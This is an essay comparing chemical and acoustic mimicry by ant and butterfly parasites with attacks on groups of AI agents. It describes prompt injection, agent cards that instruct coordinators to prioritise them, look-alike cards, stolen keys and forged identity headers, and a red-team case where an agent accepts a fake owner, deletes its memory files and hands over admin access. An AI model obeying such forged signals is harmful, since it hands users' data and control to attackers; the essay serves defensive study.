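# Hijacking the coordination signals of AI agent collectives by mimicry: what brood and social parasites show

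## How colonies and groups of AI agents coordinate by signals

Ant colonies and groups of AI agents can act together without a central controller because their members respond to one another's signals. An outsider that copies those signals can get the group to work for it. The ant *Myrmica karavajevi*, which has no workers, does this in the nests of a related species, *Myrmica scabrinodis*, where its queens smell and sound like the resident queens. *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms* (Casacci, Barbero and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a bright lamp was shone on a mixed batch of pupae, the host workers carried the parasite's pupae into the dark before their own colony's.

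An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as searching, writing files, calling other programs and reporting back. Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, mostly in ordinary text. An adversary who can write text that passes for another agent's or a supervisor's may steer the group without breaking into any machine. How well the comparison with ants holds depends on what ants and agents each respond to.

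### Signals, cues and anonymous messages

A *signal* is a trait or message that exists because of its effect on receivers. A *cue* also informs receivers, but it neither evolved nor was designed to do so. Wyatt (2014), in *Animals in a chemical world*, gives the example of carbon dioxide in breath, which blood-sucking mosquitoes use to find their hosts but which animals would breathe out anyway. The sex scent of a female silk moth, by contrast, is a pheromone, a chemical signal between members of the same species. The male's response has evolved along with the scent.

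Wyatt calls pheromones "anonymous" because a given pheromone is the same in every individual of the same kind (every mature female, say), and its message does not depend on which individual gives it off. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre saw male great peacock moths crowd round a female that was out of sight behind wire gauze and ignore females in plain view under sealed glass. The males also flocked to a cloth that had absorbed a female's smell. Bolas spiders exploit this response by synthesising the pheromones of particular moth species and catching the males that arrive.

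*Mimicry* is resemblance that makes a receiver treat the imitator as the thing it imitates. According to *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, the resemblance need only be good enough to fool the receiver. *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* bases that standard on the differences the receiver can notice, which may be much coarser than those a chemist or a human observer can measure.

Receivers may not have become more careful because simple rules usually serve them well. *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* starts from the fact that animals face a great variety of stimuli and have to sort them into those worth answering and those to ignore. A worker in a large army ant colony has some ten million nestmates and cannot know each one individually. A rule such as "tolerate whatever smells of home" takes almost no effort to apply, and it is nearly always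 right because nearly everything in the nest that smells of home belongs there.

Simple rules for following signals can go wrong even when every signal is genuine. *Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022), a study of robot swarms, describes the "ant mill", in which ants following one another's scent as usual close the trail into a loop and march round it, often until the colony collapses.

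### Four colony signals and the parasites that use them

Hughes (2008), in *Sociobiology of Communication*, lists much of what social insects communicate: which colony they belong to, their rank in it, and the location and quality of food. Social insects also signal alarm.

Social insects recognise members of their colony by *colony odour*, the blend of waxy compounds (cuticular hydrocarbons) on an insect's surface. Two ants that meet sweep their antennae over each other and decide from the blend whether they are nestmates. Wyatt classes this odour as a "signature mixture" rather than a pheromone, meaning a variable blend that receivers have to learn from a chemical profile to which diet, bacteria and contact with other individuals can all contribute. Under his definitions it is strictly a cue, whereas Hughes speaks of insects "signalling identity". The odour's variability matters more to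 an intruder than its classification. A pheromone is the same across a species, so an intruder can use one recipe in every nest, but because colony odour differs between colonies, the intruder needs either to know the local blend or to have some way of picking it up on the spot.

A signal of rank can be much simpler. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, a single alpha female lays the eggs, and she carries a compound, 9-hentriacontene, that alphas have in all colonies of the species and their subordinates lack. The colony polices this signal, at least against its own members. Nestmates detect a subordinate who begins to produce the alpha's chemicals, and they seize and immobilise her. Wyatt cites this as an example of punishment keeping a signal honest. The alpha can also dab a challenger with a droplet that prompts the others to hold her down, and Hughes reports that they sometimes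 do so for more than 24 hours.

Ants that find food lay pheromone on the way home, and other ants follow the scent without meeting the ones that laid it. Biologists call coordination through marks in a shared environment *stigmergy*. Mice and hamsters can learn to associate a pheromone with danger, but Aswale and colleagues report from earlier research that ants have not managed to unlearn their response to trails.

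Alarm signals need the fastest response. Bees, ants, wasps and termites release pheromones that draw colony mates, mark the apparent threat and set off an attack on it, according to the *Chapter 14 Summary* of an Oxford University Press textbook on animal communication. Beekeepers knew about this effect long before its chemistry was understood. Wyatt quotes Charles Butler's 1623 warning that if a keeper crushes one bee, the smell will soon force him to defend himself against the rest.

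Two kinds of parasite exploit signals like these. A *brood parasite*, such as a cuckoo, leaves its young for another parent, the host, to raise. A *social parasite* lives off the labour of an insect colony, often by exploiting the colony's communication. Hughes describes social parasites that induce workers to care for the parasite's offspring in preference to their own. Casacci and colleagues distinguish three chemical ways a parasite can avoid being recognised by the colony. It may produce the host's compounds itself (*chemical mimicry* in the narrow sense), acquire the odour from the colony (*chemical camouflage*), or carry too little of the relevant compounds for the hosts to notice it (*chemical insignificance*).

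### How groups of AI agents coordinate

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as any set of two or more AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another, either through direct channels or by changing a shared environment. These two routes closely match the biologist's distinction between a signal passed face to face and a trail on the ground. The paper adds that modern agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas older distributed software used rigid formats.

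The simplest signal is a direct message, which one agent writes and another reads and acts on. Agents from different organisations also need a way to find each other, so Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. Under A2A, every agent has an *agent card*, a machine-readable description of its name, skills, address and authentication method. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that a client normally fetches the card from a fixed location on the agent's website. Version 1.0 of the protocol dates from March 2026. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, and the Agentic AI Foundation has hosted it since August 2026.

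A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client sees the agent's card and, later, progress reports on the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, underlying model or plans. This is less information than an ant gets by touching a stranger with its antennae. Ghumare remarks that a routing agent reads the card's skills section to decide whether to send work, and that the examples there are closer to advertising copy than to documentation. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, the reference page for one version of the format, defines the name and description as text strings for humans to read.

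A second protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data such as a calendar, a database or a search engine. Agents commonly use it alongside A2A, which covers delegating work to other agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reviews these protocols, lists agent spoofing, in which one agent poses as another, among the risks of collaboration across organisations.

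Agents also coordinate by writing plans, summaries and histories into a shared memory for other agents to use later. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, points out that stored information can influence agents again after the exchange that produced it has ended. Robot swarms use stigmergy more literally. Engineers have adapted ants' trails and termites' building methods for exploration, foraging, task allocation and construction, sometimes with virtual pheromone that exists only as numbers on a map.

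Yang and colleagues also require evidence that interaction between agents changes the outcome before they attribute a weakness to the group rather than to its individual members. The same standard applies to the animals. A cuckoo's egg mostly tests the judgement of a single pair of parents, whereas an ant parasite exploits a society, since workers that have accepted it share the colony's food and care with it. Brood parasites are therefore the better model for the deception of one receiver, and social parasites for what happens when many receivers act on the same false signal.

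### Data and instructions in one stream

Text works well as a counterfeit signal because of how language models read it. *Prompt injection* is an attack in which a model treats text that it should only process, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later read.

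Database software once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can now fix this properly because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, since it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that a less privileged outsider can persuade to use its own privileges.

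Developers use special tags to mark the source of each part of the text a model processes. The tags divide the text into roles, such as the system's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and each role carries a different degree of authority. The model should treat tool output as information and never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep to these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation about gardening.

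The probe gave the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, and 83% when all tags were removed. When the entire conversation was tagged as user text, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The model was identifying the speaker by style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion about the speaker, from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a close artificial counterpart of Fabre's moths, except that the correct label was present all along and the style of the text outweighed it.

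Security engineers distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who sent a message, from *authorisation*, which establishes what that sender may ask for. A finance clerk may confirm that an email ordering a transfer came from the new intern and still have to refuse it, because interns may not order transfers. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, provides only authentication. Colony odour serves both purposes badly, since an ant that smells right can move freely through the nest. Groups of AI agents can also lose information about who sent a message and what it was for. Yang and colleagues note that each exchange may be valid by itself while a summary or a handover drops the origin or purpose that a later decision depends on.

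| Colony signal | What nestmates do | Counterpart among agents | What other agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership odour | Tolerate and feed the bearer | Agent identity, registry entry, agent card | Admit the agent and send it work |
| Rank badge | Defer to the bearer | Role label, or a claim to be the user or coordinator | Follow its instructions |
| Trail | Follow it and reinforce it | Entry in shared memory, plan or task record; virtual pheromone | Build on it as established |
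| Alarm | Gather and attack, or scatter | Warning, error report, accusation against an agent | Stop work, or isolate the agent named |

These pairings are based on function and are looser than a table suggests. A pheromone triggers one fixed response from a small repertoire, so forging an ant's alarm signal produces only alarm. With text, an attacker can forge an instruction to do anything, and the damage is limited only by the tools the agent can use, which may include email, payments or the ability to delegate to other agents. In this respect, the animal cases probably understate the danger.

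### When mimicry pays

Mimicry benefits an imitator when the receiver's response is valuable, the signal is easy to copy, and the signal is hard for the receiver to check. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014), a study of predators and prey in a digital system where prey could evolve to change their appearance, supports the first condition. It starts from the observation that when a warning signal brings large benefits, another species often evolves to copy it. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* derives deception from conditions close to the other two. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other does not and chooses what signal to send. When signals take little effort to send, this unequal knowledge naturally leads to deceptive imitation among rational players.

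Receivers can be better off tolerating forged signals when checking every signal would use more resources than it saves. Suppose that a fraction *p* of incoming signals are forgeries, that a receiver loses *L* units of resources by answering a forgery, and that checking a signal uses *c* units. A receiver that never checks loses *pL* per signal on average, while one that always checks, and never errs, uses *c*. Checking is worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than *c*, so if one signal in a thousand is a forgery, the loss from answering it has to be more than a thousand times the resources used by a check. Rare forgers thus benefit from the honesty of other signallers, and a host that answers them may be behaving sensibly.

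Agents meet all three conditions, and they are more vulnerable than ants on the second. An insect has to synthesise the right hydrocarbons or rub them off its hosts, whereas anyone can copy text exactly with almost no effort. Checks take time, computation or a human's attention, which people use agents to save. The calculation also assumes that *p* is fairly stable, which suits animals better than software. In nature the share of forgeries shifts over generations, but a human adversary can send ten thousand in an afternoon and aim them at the receivers with the most to lose. A reasonable policy of not checking may therefore become ruinous within a day.

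### Who has drawn the comparison

The standard treatment of the biology is Wyatt's (2014) *Breaking the code*, a chapter on "illicit signalers and receivers". Wyatt argues that other organisms could exploit any pheromone or chemical recognition system. He says many of his examples involve ants with their guests and parasites because chemical communication is best understood in insects, and he expects similar relationships to be found widely elsewhere. Ants may therefore be prominent as much because biologists have studied them as because they are especially easy to deceive.

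In swarm robotics, Aswale and colleagues simulated an attack that used false food trails to mislead an artificial swarm. As precedents, they cite the guests of ant colonies and the slave-making ants whose "propaganda" scent throws a victim colony into panic. To their knowledge, nobody had studied misleading pheromone in an artificial swarm before, and they note that earlier work in the field had assumed that every robot cooperates.

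*The Cyber Immune System* (Tallam, 2025) compares cybersecurity with parasitology. It likens malware that poses as legitimate software to parasites that mimic host cells, phishing to parasites that manipulate their host's behaviour, and security testing to vaccination. Tallam's main thesis is that attackers, like parasites, make systems stronger by exposing their weaknesses. The paper argues this by analogy, without experiments. Its model throughout is a body with an immune system, which poses a different problem from a colony whose members have to recognise one another. It does not discuss colony signals or AI agents.

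Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call the study of multi-agent security "neglected and scattered across disciplines". They list cryptography, game theory, network science and AI safety among the fields that hold parts of it, but not behavioural ecology. The comparison between parasites and hijacked agents therefore draws on work by researchers who mostly do not cite one another, and it is not an established theory. Nobody has yet used it to predict which agent signals will fail first and then tested the prediction.

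## Passing as a member of the group

Parasites can get past an ant colony's odour check by copying the scent, taking it from the hosts, or carrying almost none. These methods have rough counterparts among AI agents. An impostor may use a look-alike name or forged self-description, present a stolen credential, or join a system that doesn't require agents to prove who they are.

### How an ant checks a newcomer

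Ants recognise nestmates by scent. Workers exchange hydrocarbons whenever they groom and feed one another, which blends their individual scents into a common one called the "gestalt odour". Each worker holds an internal template of that blend, the scent it expects any nestmate to have. When it meets another insect, it compares the newcomer's scent with the template. It moves on if the two are close enough, but otherwise it may chase, bite or sting the newcomer.

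Lorenzi explains in *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts* (2021) that residents can detect three kinds of difference. Insects of another species carry different compounds. Members of another colony of the same species usually carry the same compounds in different proportions. Insects also differ in the total amount they carry, and residents respond aggressively only above a certain concentration. Newly emerged adults have few hydrocarbons on their surface, and even foreign colonies tolerate them.

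Workers therefore look mainly for signs of foreignness. Some carpenter ants attacked nestmates that carried a single extra compound, according to earlier research cited in *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues, 2011). A worker has to balance the risk of attacking a genuine nestmate if it is too strict (*false rejection*) against the risk of letting in an impostor if it is too lenient (*false acceptance*).

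The colony's scent also drifts with its diet, its nesting material and the season, so colony members have to keep updating their template. This drift makes the scent harder to match for a parasite that synthesises its own copy, because a genetically fixed blend can't change with the scent of a particular nest. Von Beeren and colleagues suggest this as a reason why parasites only distantly related to their hosts acquire the scent more often than they synthesise it.

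### Copying the scent, taking it, or having none

Caterpillars of *Phengaris* butterflies do make their own copy, and they seem to avoid the problem of drift by imitating ant brood. Brood scent is simpler than worker scent and is probably much the same in every colony of the host species. A parasite whose scent is fixed apparently does best to copy the scent that varies least. The caterpillars synthesise some of the brood compounds, and the ants carry the caterpillars into the nest. Ants adopted *Phengaris alcon* caterpillars faster when the match was closer.

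Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) note in *Hydrocarbon Signatures of the Ectoparasitoid Sphecophaga vesparum Shows Wasp Host Dependency* that odour alone rarely reveals whether a parasite has made its own copy of the host's odour or taken it from the host. Von Beeren and colleagues used a tracer to address this problem in Malaysia. They studied the silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila*, a small wingless insect that lives among army ants (*Leptogenys distinguenda*), steals their food and often rubs itself against them. They coated 60 newly hatched ants with a hydrocarbon containing a heavy form of hydrogen, which no animal in the nest would have made. They then housed these ants for three days with 100 untreated workers, 21 silverfish and, as a control, ten woodlouse-like isopods that the ants ignored.

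After three days the silverfish carried as much of the tracer as the coated ants, about 45 nanograms per square millimetre of body surface. The untreated workers carried about 11 and the isopods almost none. Isopods held the compound when the researchers coated them directly, so the control isopods carried so little because they lacked contact with the ants.

A second experiment tested whether the stolen scent does the silverfish any good. The researchers kept some silverfish away from their hosts for six or nine days and left others in place. They then put each animal in a nest with 200 ants from its own colony, recorded up to 50 encounters, and calculated the share that were aggressive. In a parallel set of chemical tests they measured resemblance to the hosts with a standard index. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the amounts of compound *i* in two odours, then

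similarity = 1 − Σ|*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*| / Σ(*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*),

which gives 1 for identical odours and 0 for odours with no compound in common.

Silverfish separated from their host ants resembled them less and met more aggression in all four colonies where the researchers made the comparison. Ants seized 4% of the 53 silverfish that had stayed with the colony, 26% of the 38 that had spent six days apart and 20% of the 15 that had spent nine days apart. The seizure figures are weaker evidence than the aggression scores because most of the roughly ten seizures in the six-day group came from one colony, which seized all eight of its separated silverfish.

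Two further controls make it unlikely that captivity itself provoked the ants. Silverfish that spent six days apart and then 24 hours with 50 newly hatched ants regained much of their chemical resemblance to the colony, which treated them more gently than silverfish that had not spent the extra day with ants. Ant workers that had been kept apart met almost no aggression on their return (five of 2,777 encounters), because they make their own hydrocarbons, while silverfish have to keep replenishing theirs from the ants.

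Queens of *Polyergus*, the kidnapper ants, take the scent of one individual, the host colony's queen. These ants depend on workers of the related genus *Formica* for everything from brood care to foraging. A newly mated queen follows a raiding party into a *Formica* nest and kills the resident queen. Torres, Tonione and colleagues (2018) describe in *Genetic and chemical divergence among host races of a socially parasitic ant* how she acquires the dead queen's chemical cues, and how the workers then accept her and help raise her first brood. Her own workers later raid other *Formica* colonies for pupae, which grow up to replace the ageing *Formica* workers.

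A parasitic ant queen has to survive long enough to reach the host queen. Before they invade, queens of the European species *Polyergus rufescens* have only traces of the hydrocarbons that make up an ant's scent. They take on a fuller, host-like scent once they have settled in. Lorenzi infers that a lack of scent may help a parasite get in but be a disadvantage in the long run.

The paper wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* has no workers, so it moves in with a lone founding female of another wasp, *Polistes biglumis*, and makes her rear its young. Before the invasion it is nearly scentless, with about 20% of the hydrocarbons its host carries. Its blend later shifts to match the host's, but the total stays low all summer. This lack of scent, called chemical insignificance, probably makes the parasite more likely to dry out, because the same waxy layer holds in water. Lorenzi analysed 89 hours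 of film from 45 parasitised nests and found that the parasites were less active than their hosts and rested more often on the shaded back of the nest, although dominant wasps normally sit at the front. Lorenzi acknowledges that this evidence for a drying risk is only correlational.

A weak scent does not guarantee safety. Ants attacked the separated silverfish even though the silverfish carried only 10–13% of the concentration found on their hosts, proportionally less than the wasp did. The remaining scent may have had the wrong composition, or these ants may respond to lower concentrations than the wasps do. Von Beeren and colleagues could not tell which property of the odour the ants were reacting to.

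### How an agent finds a partner

Agents that use the A2A protocol usually have no prior contact with each other, and the agent card takes the place of the scent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how one agent selects another. A user gives a coordinating agent a task and the web addresses of one or more possible partners. The protocol does not specify where the addresses come from, so a registry may supply them or a developer may type them in. The coordinating agent requests a card from each address and gives the card's free text to its language model, which decides whether to use the agent. If the model chooses the agent, the coordinating agent sends the task to the address on the card and returns the result to the user, without any human needing to read the cards.

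Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, eight of them required. The fields for login requirements and for a cryptographic signature are optional, and even a signature would show only who published the card.

A coordinating agent thus has no template to compare a stranger with, whereas an ant knows from living in its colony what a member should smell like. When the agent reads an unfamiliar agent's card, it has only that agent's own description to judge by. It can check how well the description suits the task, but an agent that claims to do everything well will match nearly every request, including the currency conversions that an honest specialist offers as its only service.

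LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* demonstrates the mechanism. SpiderLabs, the security company's research team, set up four dummy agents and asked the coordinating model for a currency conversion. One agent was a currency converter, and another had a card containing a claim of general excellence and an instruction to give it priority. The model identified the converter as the direct match in its written reasoning, but then chose the agent with the self-promoting card. An attacker controlling that agent would receive the user's data and could return a false answer. Because the card contained both a claim and an instruction, the demonstration cannot show which of them led the model to choose it.

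*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of wording. In its tests, two models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. When the researchers made the two descriptions similar in tone, the models still chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time. They also favoured shorter names (97%) and longer descriptions (90%). None of these traits is evidence that an agent can do the work, and an honest company could exploit the same preferences by rewording how it presents its agent.

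Exaggeration of this kind has already appeared in public, but barely. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read every card and, after discussion, classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and stated, amid ordinary marketing text, that this agent should be the top recommendation. The search would miss agents inside company networks, so the count is a poor measure of how widely businesses use A2A.

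Language models vary widely in how well they detect exaggeration in cards. The researchers added unsupported performance claims or biased comparisons to each of 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught all 60, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75% and the small open model Phi-4 caught 17%. On a separate set of wholly invented cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86%. Most of the models were better at detecting cards that contained explicit commands, probably because exaggerated claims look so much like normal advertising.

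Screening also involves the ant's trade-off between strictness and leniency. On the 310 real cards, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every card that the human readers distrusted, but it also flagged 46% of the benign ones, so a company that relied on it would turn away almost half of its honest partners. GPT-5.5 flagged only 5% of the benign cards, but it missed 11% of the distrusted ones.

### Look-alike cards

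A forger who wants the work meant for one particular agent can imitate that agent's card. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested forgeries that differed from the original in a single detail, such as a letter replaced by a lookalike from another alphabet, a changed web address or a slightly different version number. Each model had to pick the genuine card from a set in which all the others were forgeries. In 300 cases across travel, healthcare and finance, the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed about 82% of the time on average.

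That failure rate should be compared with chance. If a set contains one genuine card and *k* forgeries, a blind guess fails with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). The main test used ten forgeries, so guessing would have failed 91% of the time, and the models failed somewhat less often. In a smaller test with three, five and seven forgeries, the models failed 76%, 87% and 95% of the time, against 75%, 83% and 88% for guessing. The models could barely tell the cards apart, but they did not strongly prefer the forgeries either. Li and colleagues present the rising failure rates as growing vulnerability, but chance alone would produce most of the rise.

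The task was also harder than an ant's. One version of the instructions asked only for a card that could do the job, and a near-copy meets that condition as well as the original. Even a careful reader could not tell whether version 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 was authentic without having seen the real card. The test therefore mainly shows that a model cannot recognise a member of the group without an earlier record of that member.

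### Stolen credentials and unchecked positions

Stealing a credential, such as a password or an access key, is the nearest equivalent to taking the scent. A service that checks only the credential treats whoever holds it as the rightful owner. The thief's match is complete immediately, whereas even silverfish living in the nest had only about half their hosts' hydrocarbon concentration. A stolen credential also does not fade after a week apart from its owner, but works until it expires or somebody cancels it.

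Cancellation can be very quick when the defender has planted the key as bait. In one trial in *Optional Traps* (2026), a group of attacking agents and one legitimate agent had access to a gateway that offered a fake "leaked" key. The gateway cut off three agents the first time each one used the key, between 39 and 59 seconds after serving the bait, and refused all 58 of their later requests. In another case, the legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it tried the leaked one and lost its access too. Such bait detects the use of a stolen credential but not the intent behind it, so it also produces false rejections.

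Some groups of agents have no identity check for an impostor to defeat. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent by its position in the workflow. Any program that answers at the right point, in the right format, is accepted as the agent assigned there. The risk is greatest after an error, when the coordinator calls the same position again without checking that the same agent is replying. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated failed calls with no such check. These runs establish that the weakness exists, but they do not measure how often an attacker could exploit it.

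The comparison with the scentless wasp is loose here, because wasps check newcomers and the parasite gives them too little scent to react to, whereas a pipeline of this sort doesn't check agents at all. The remedy also differs. A colony that attacked every insect with a weak scent would kill its own newly emerged members, but software can refuse any agent that doesn't present a credential.

### How often agents accept a false identity

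Several studies from 2026 tested how agents respond to forged identities, and the results depended heavily on the model and on what else it could see. *SudoBench* (2026) gave ten models documents containing a forged header that attributed the text to an authenticated colleague. The software's own header, above the document, marked the source as unauthenticated. The models followed the forgery in 8 of 150 runs. A forged line granting extra permissions, which is closer to a claim of rank, worked in 17 of 150.

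Neither forgery ever succeeded against six of the ten models. That is encouraging, but each model had only 30 runs, and a model that failed one time in 20 would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30. The forgeries were also plain, and according to the paper, cleverer wording or attacks spread over many turns would probably succeed more often. Newer models seem harder to fool. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that, across 14,294 spoofed trials, the rate of unsafe deletion commands ranged from 80% for GPT-4o mini to zero for eight newer models.

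A model can resist a forged header and still give too much weight to a label that its own software displays. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a coordinating agent divide work among four others, one of which had a harmful goal. Each agent had a label that could show whether it belonged to the coordinator's model family. When the labels were true, the coordinator obtained the harmful agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers swapped the labels for family members and outsiders, the figure rose to 74.6%. The full benchmark has 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs.

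The effect was much smaller by the time the group acted. The harmful response determined the group's action in 18.1% of tasks with true family labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Mao and colleagues attribute the shift to the labels, but in the paired examples they print, the set of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole shift.

Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences tested. With one coordinating model it improved 20 of 24 measures, although the harm remaining at the end rose slightly in two of the three software environments. Ants could hardly adopt this defence, because workers that ignored odour would have little else to identify group members by. Without labels, a coordinating agent can at least examine the work it gets back.

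*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email and chat accounts. One researcher impersonated an agent's owner, rather than a peer, by changing a chat display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent accepted the name there, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access.

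This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It does show that an agent may fail to make a check it is capable of making. The agent could still have compared the user number, but its earlier suspicions had not carried over from the old channel. An ant brings its template to every encounter, whereas an agent's knowledge of who belongs may be limited to the current conversation unless its developers store the owner's number where the agent will always read it.

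### Odour is approximate and text is exact

The comparison between colonies and agents is weakest for copying. An odour varies continuously in dozens of compounds, so a parasite's match is nearly always partial, and small improvements can help the parasite. Lorenzi notes that among beetles living with *Eciton* army ants, the more accurate mimics are better integrated into the colony. A forger of text, by contrast, gets every character right at the first attempt. Biological findings about how good a copy has to be therefore apply poorly to agents.

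Exact comparison can also help the defender. An ant cannot verify that two odours are identical, but ordinary software can compare two texts character by character and will catch a substituted letter every time if it has the genuine text on file. Near-copies get past language models because the models process text for its meaning and tend to miss such details.

A forged agent card usually has to give a different address for receiving work, because the genuine address would send every task to the genuine agent. A coordinator with a list of trusted addresses can therefore reject the forgery without judging the card's description. The exception is when an attacker has taken over the genuine agent's website, because the false card then comes from the right address.

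## Claiming the rank or role that others obey

Ant workers tend the queen more than one another, and when something disturbs the nest they carry some of the brood to safety before the rest. A parasite that already passes as a member of the colony can therefore gain more by passing as an important one. Similarly, AI agents follow a user or a coordinator and act on a teammate's report, but might refuse the same words from a stranger. An attacker who words a request in the form those trusted senders use may get the group to obey it.

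### Caterpillars that sound like queens

Caterpillars of *Phengaris* butterflies (also called *Maculinea*) get into *Myrmica* ant nests by smelling like brood, and they stay for 11 to 23 months. Some species, such as *Maculinea teleius*, hide in remote chambers and come out to eat the ants' young. The "cuckoo" species, such as *M. alcon* and *M. rebeli*, stay among the brood, where workers feed them mouth to mouth.

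The caterpillars also make sounds, like the ants. *Myrmica* ants produce faint pulses by rubbing a scraper against a ridged part of the abdomen, and queens sound different from workers. Sala, Casacci and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics*, studied *M. alcon* and *M. teleius* at a site in northern Italy where both live with the same ant, *Myrmica scabrinodis*. They placed ants and caterpillars on a microphone and compared the loudness, main frequency, frequency range and length of the pulses.

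The researchers combined these differences into a single distance, which is smaller for sounds that are more alike. *M. alcon* caterpillars that had settled in a nest were at a distance of 1.46 from queens and 2.92 from workers, and they sounded more like queens than the colony's own workers did.

To test whether ants respond to the sound alone, Sala and colleagues put ten workers in a small arena with two speakers under a thin layer of soil and played recordings for ten minutes. They counted five kinds of friendly behaviour: walking onto the speaker, touching it with the antennae, standing guard on it, turning abruptly towards it and digging above it. Over 81 playbacks with nine colonies, every ant or caterpillar sound drew more of this behaviour than white noise, and no worker attacked or showed alarm. Workers reacted more strongly to queens' sounds than to workers' sounds. Recordings of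 settled *M. alcon* caterpillars drew more reactions than those of caterpillars that had not yet met ants.

Walking made up 54% of the responses and guarding only 9%, so the playbacks are better evidence that the sounds attract workers than that workers treat their source as a queen. *M. teleius* also complicates the explanation, because its sounds became more like a queen's after it entered the nest, yet workers reacted more to the sounds it had made beforehand. The ants must be responding to more than the four properties the researchers measured. Sala and colleagues think sound may also help a caterpillar get picked up in the first place.

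### What workers rescue first

Rescue experiments come closer to measuring rank, because workers in an emergency must choose what to save. Thomas, Elmes and colleagues (*Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants*, 2013) housed five *M. rebeli* caterpillars with 20 workers, five ant pupae, five large ant larvae and five small ones. They then uncovered the brood chamber, set up a replacement nearby and recorded the order in which workers moved the brood. Workers generally take pupae first, then large larvae, then small ones.

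Three hours after the caterpillars arrived, workers seldom rescued them and took them last when they did. After the caterpillars had spent a week with their natural host, workers gave them the same priority as the ants' own pupae and rescued them before the small larvae. In nests of non-host *Myrmica* species, workers rescued only 20% of the caterpillars, and did so after saving the small larvae. The 20% may be an overestimate, because those workers had already killed many caterpillars and the survivors may have been the best suited to the nest. In the Spanish Pyrenees, only 24% of caterpillars entered nests of *Myrmica schencki*, but every adult butterfly recorded over five years came from one of those nests.

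Thomas and colleagues attribute the caterpillars' status to scent, since caterpillars from Spain and Poland secrete different compounds that match their different hosts. Their experiment cannot rule out a contribution from sound, because live caterpillars produce both. Playing the sound through a speaker isolates it but gives workers nothing to feed or carry. Di Giulio, Maurizi and colleagues (2015), in *The Pied Piper*, combine the two explanations, with scent getting a parasite accepted and sound then raising its status. That is plausible, but neither the live-caterpillar nor the speaker experiments test it directly.

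Casacci and colleagues tested both how host workers rescue the parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi* and how they respond to its sounds, but used parasites of different ages in the two tests. In the lamp test described earlier, workers rescued the parasite's pupae ahead of even the host's queen pupae, although the times in seconds did not differ reliably. Workers paid as much attention to recordings of adult parasite queens as to recordings of host queens.

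### A rhythm shared with ants

The caterpillars that depend most on ants also share a rhythm with them. De Gregorio, Sondej and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythmic Signaling of Ants and Butterflies With Varying Degrees of Myrmecophily*, analysed recordings of two kinds of ant and nine butterfly species. Some of the butterflies have no association with ants and others cannot live without them. For each pair of successive intervals between pulses, *t₁* and *t₂*, the researchers calculated

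*r* = *t₁* / (*t₁* + *t₂*).

A steady beat gives *r* = 1/2. If one interval lasts twice as long as its neighbour, *r* is 1/3 or 2/3. The researchers call this pattern "double meter", and biologists had previously reported it mainly in primates.

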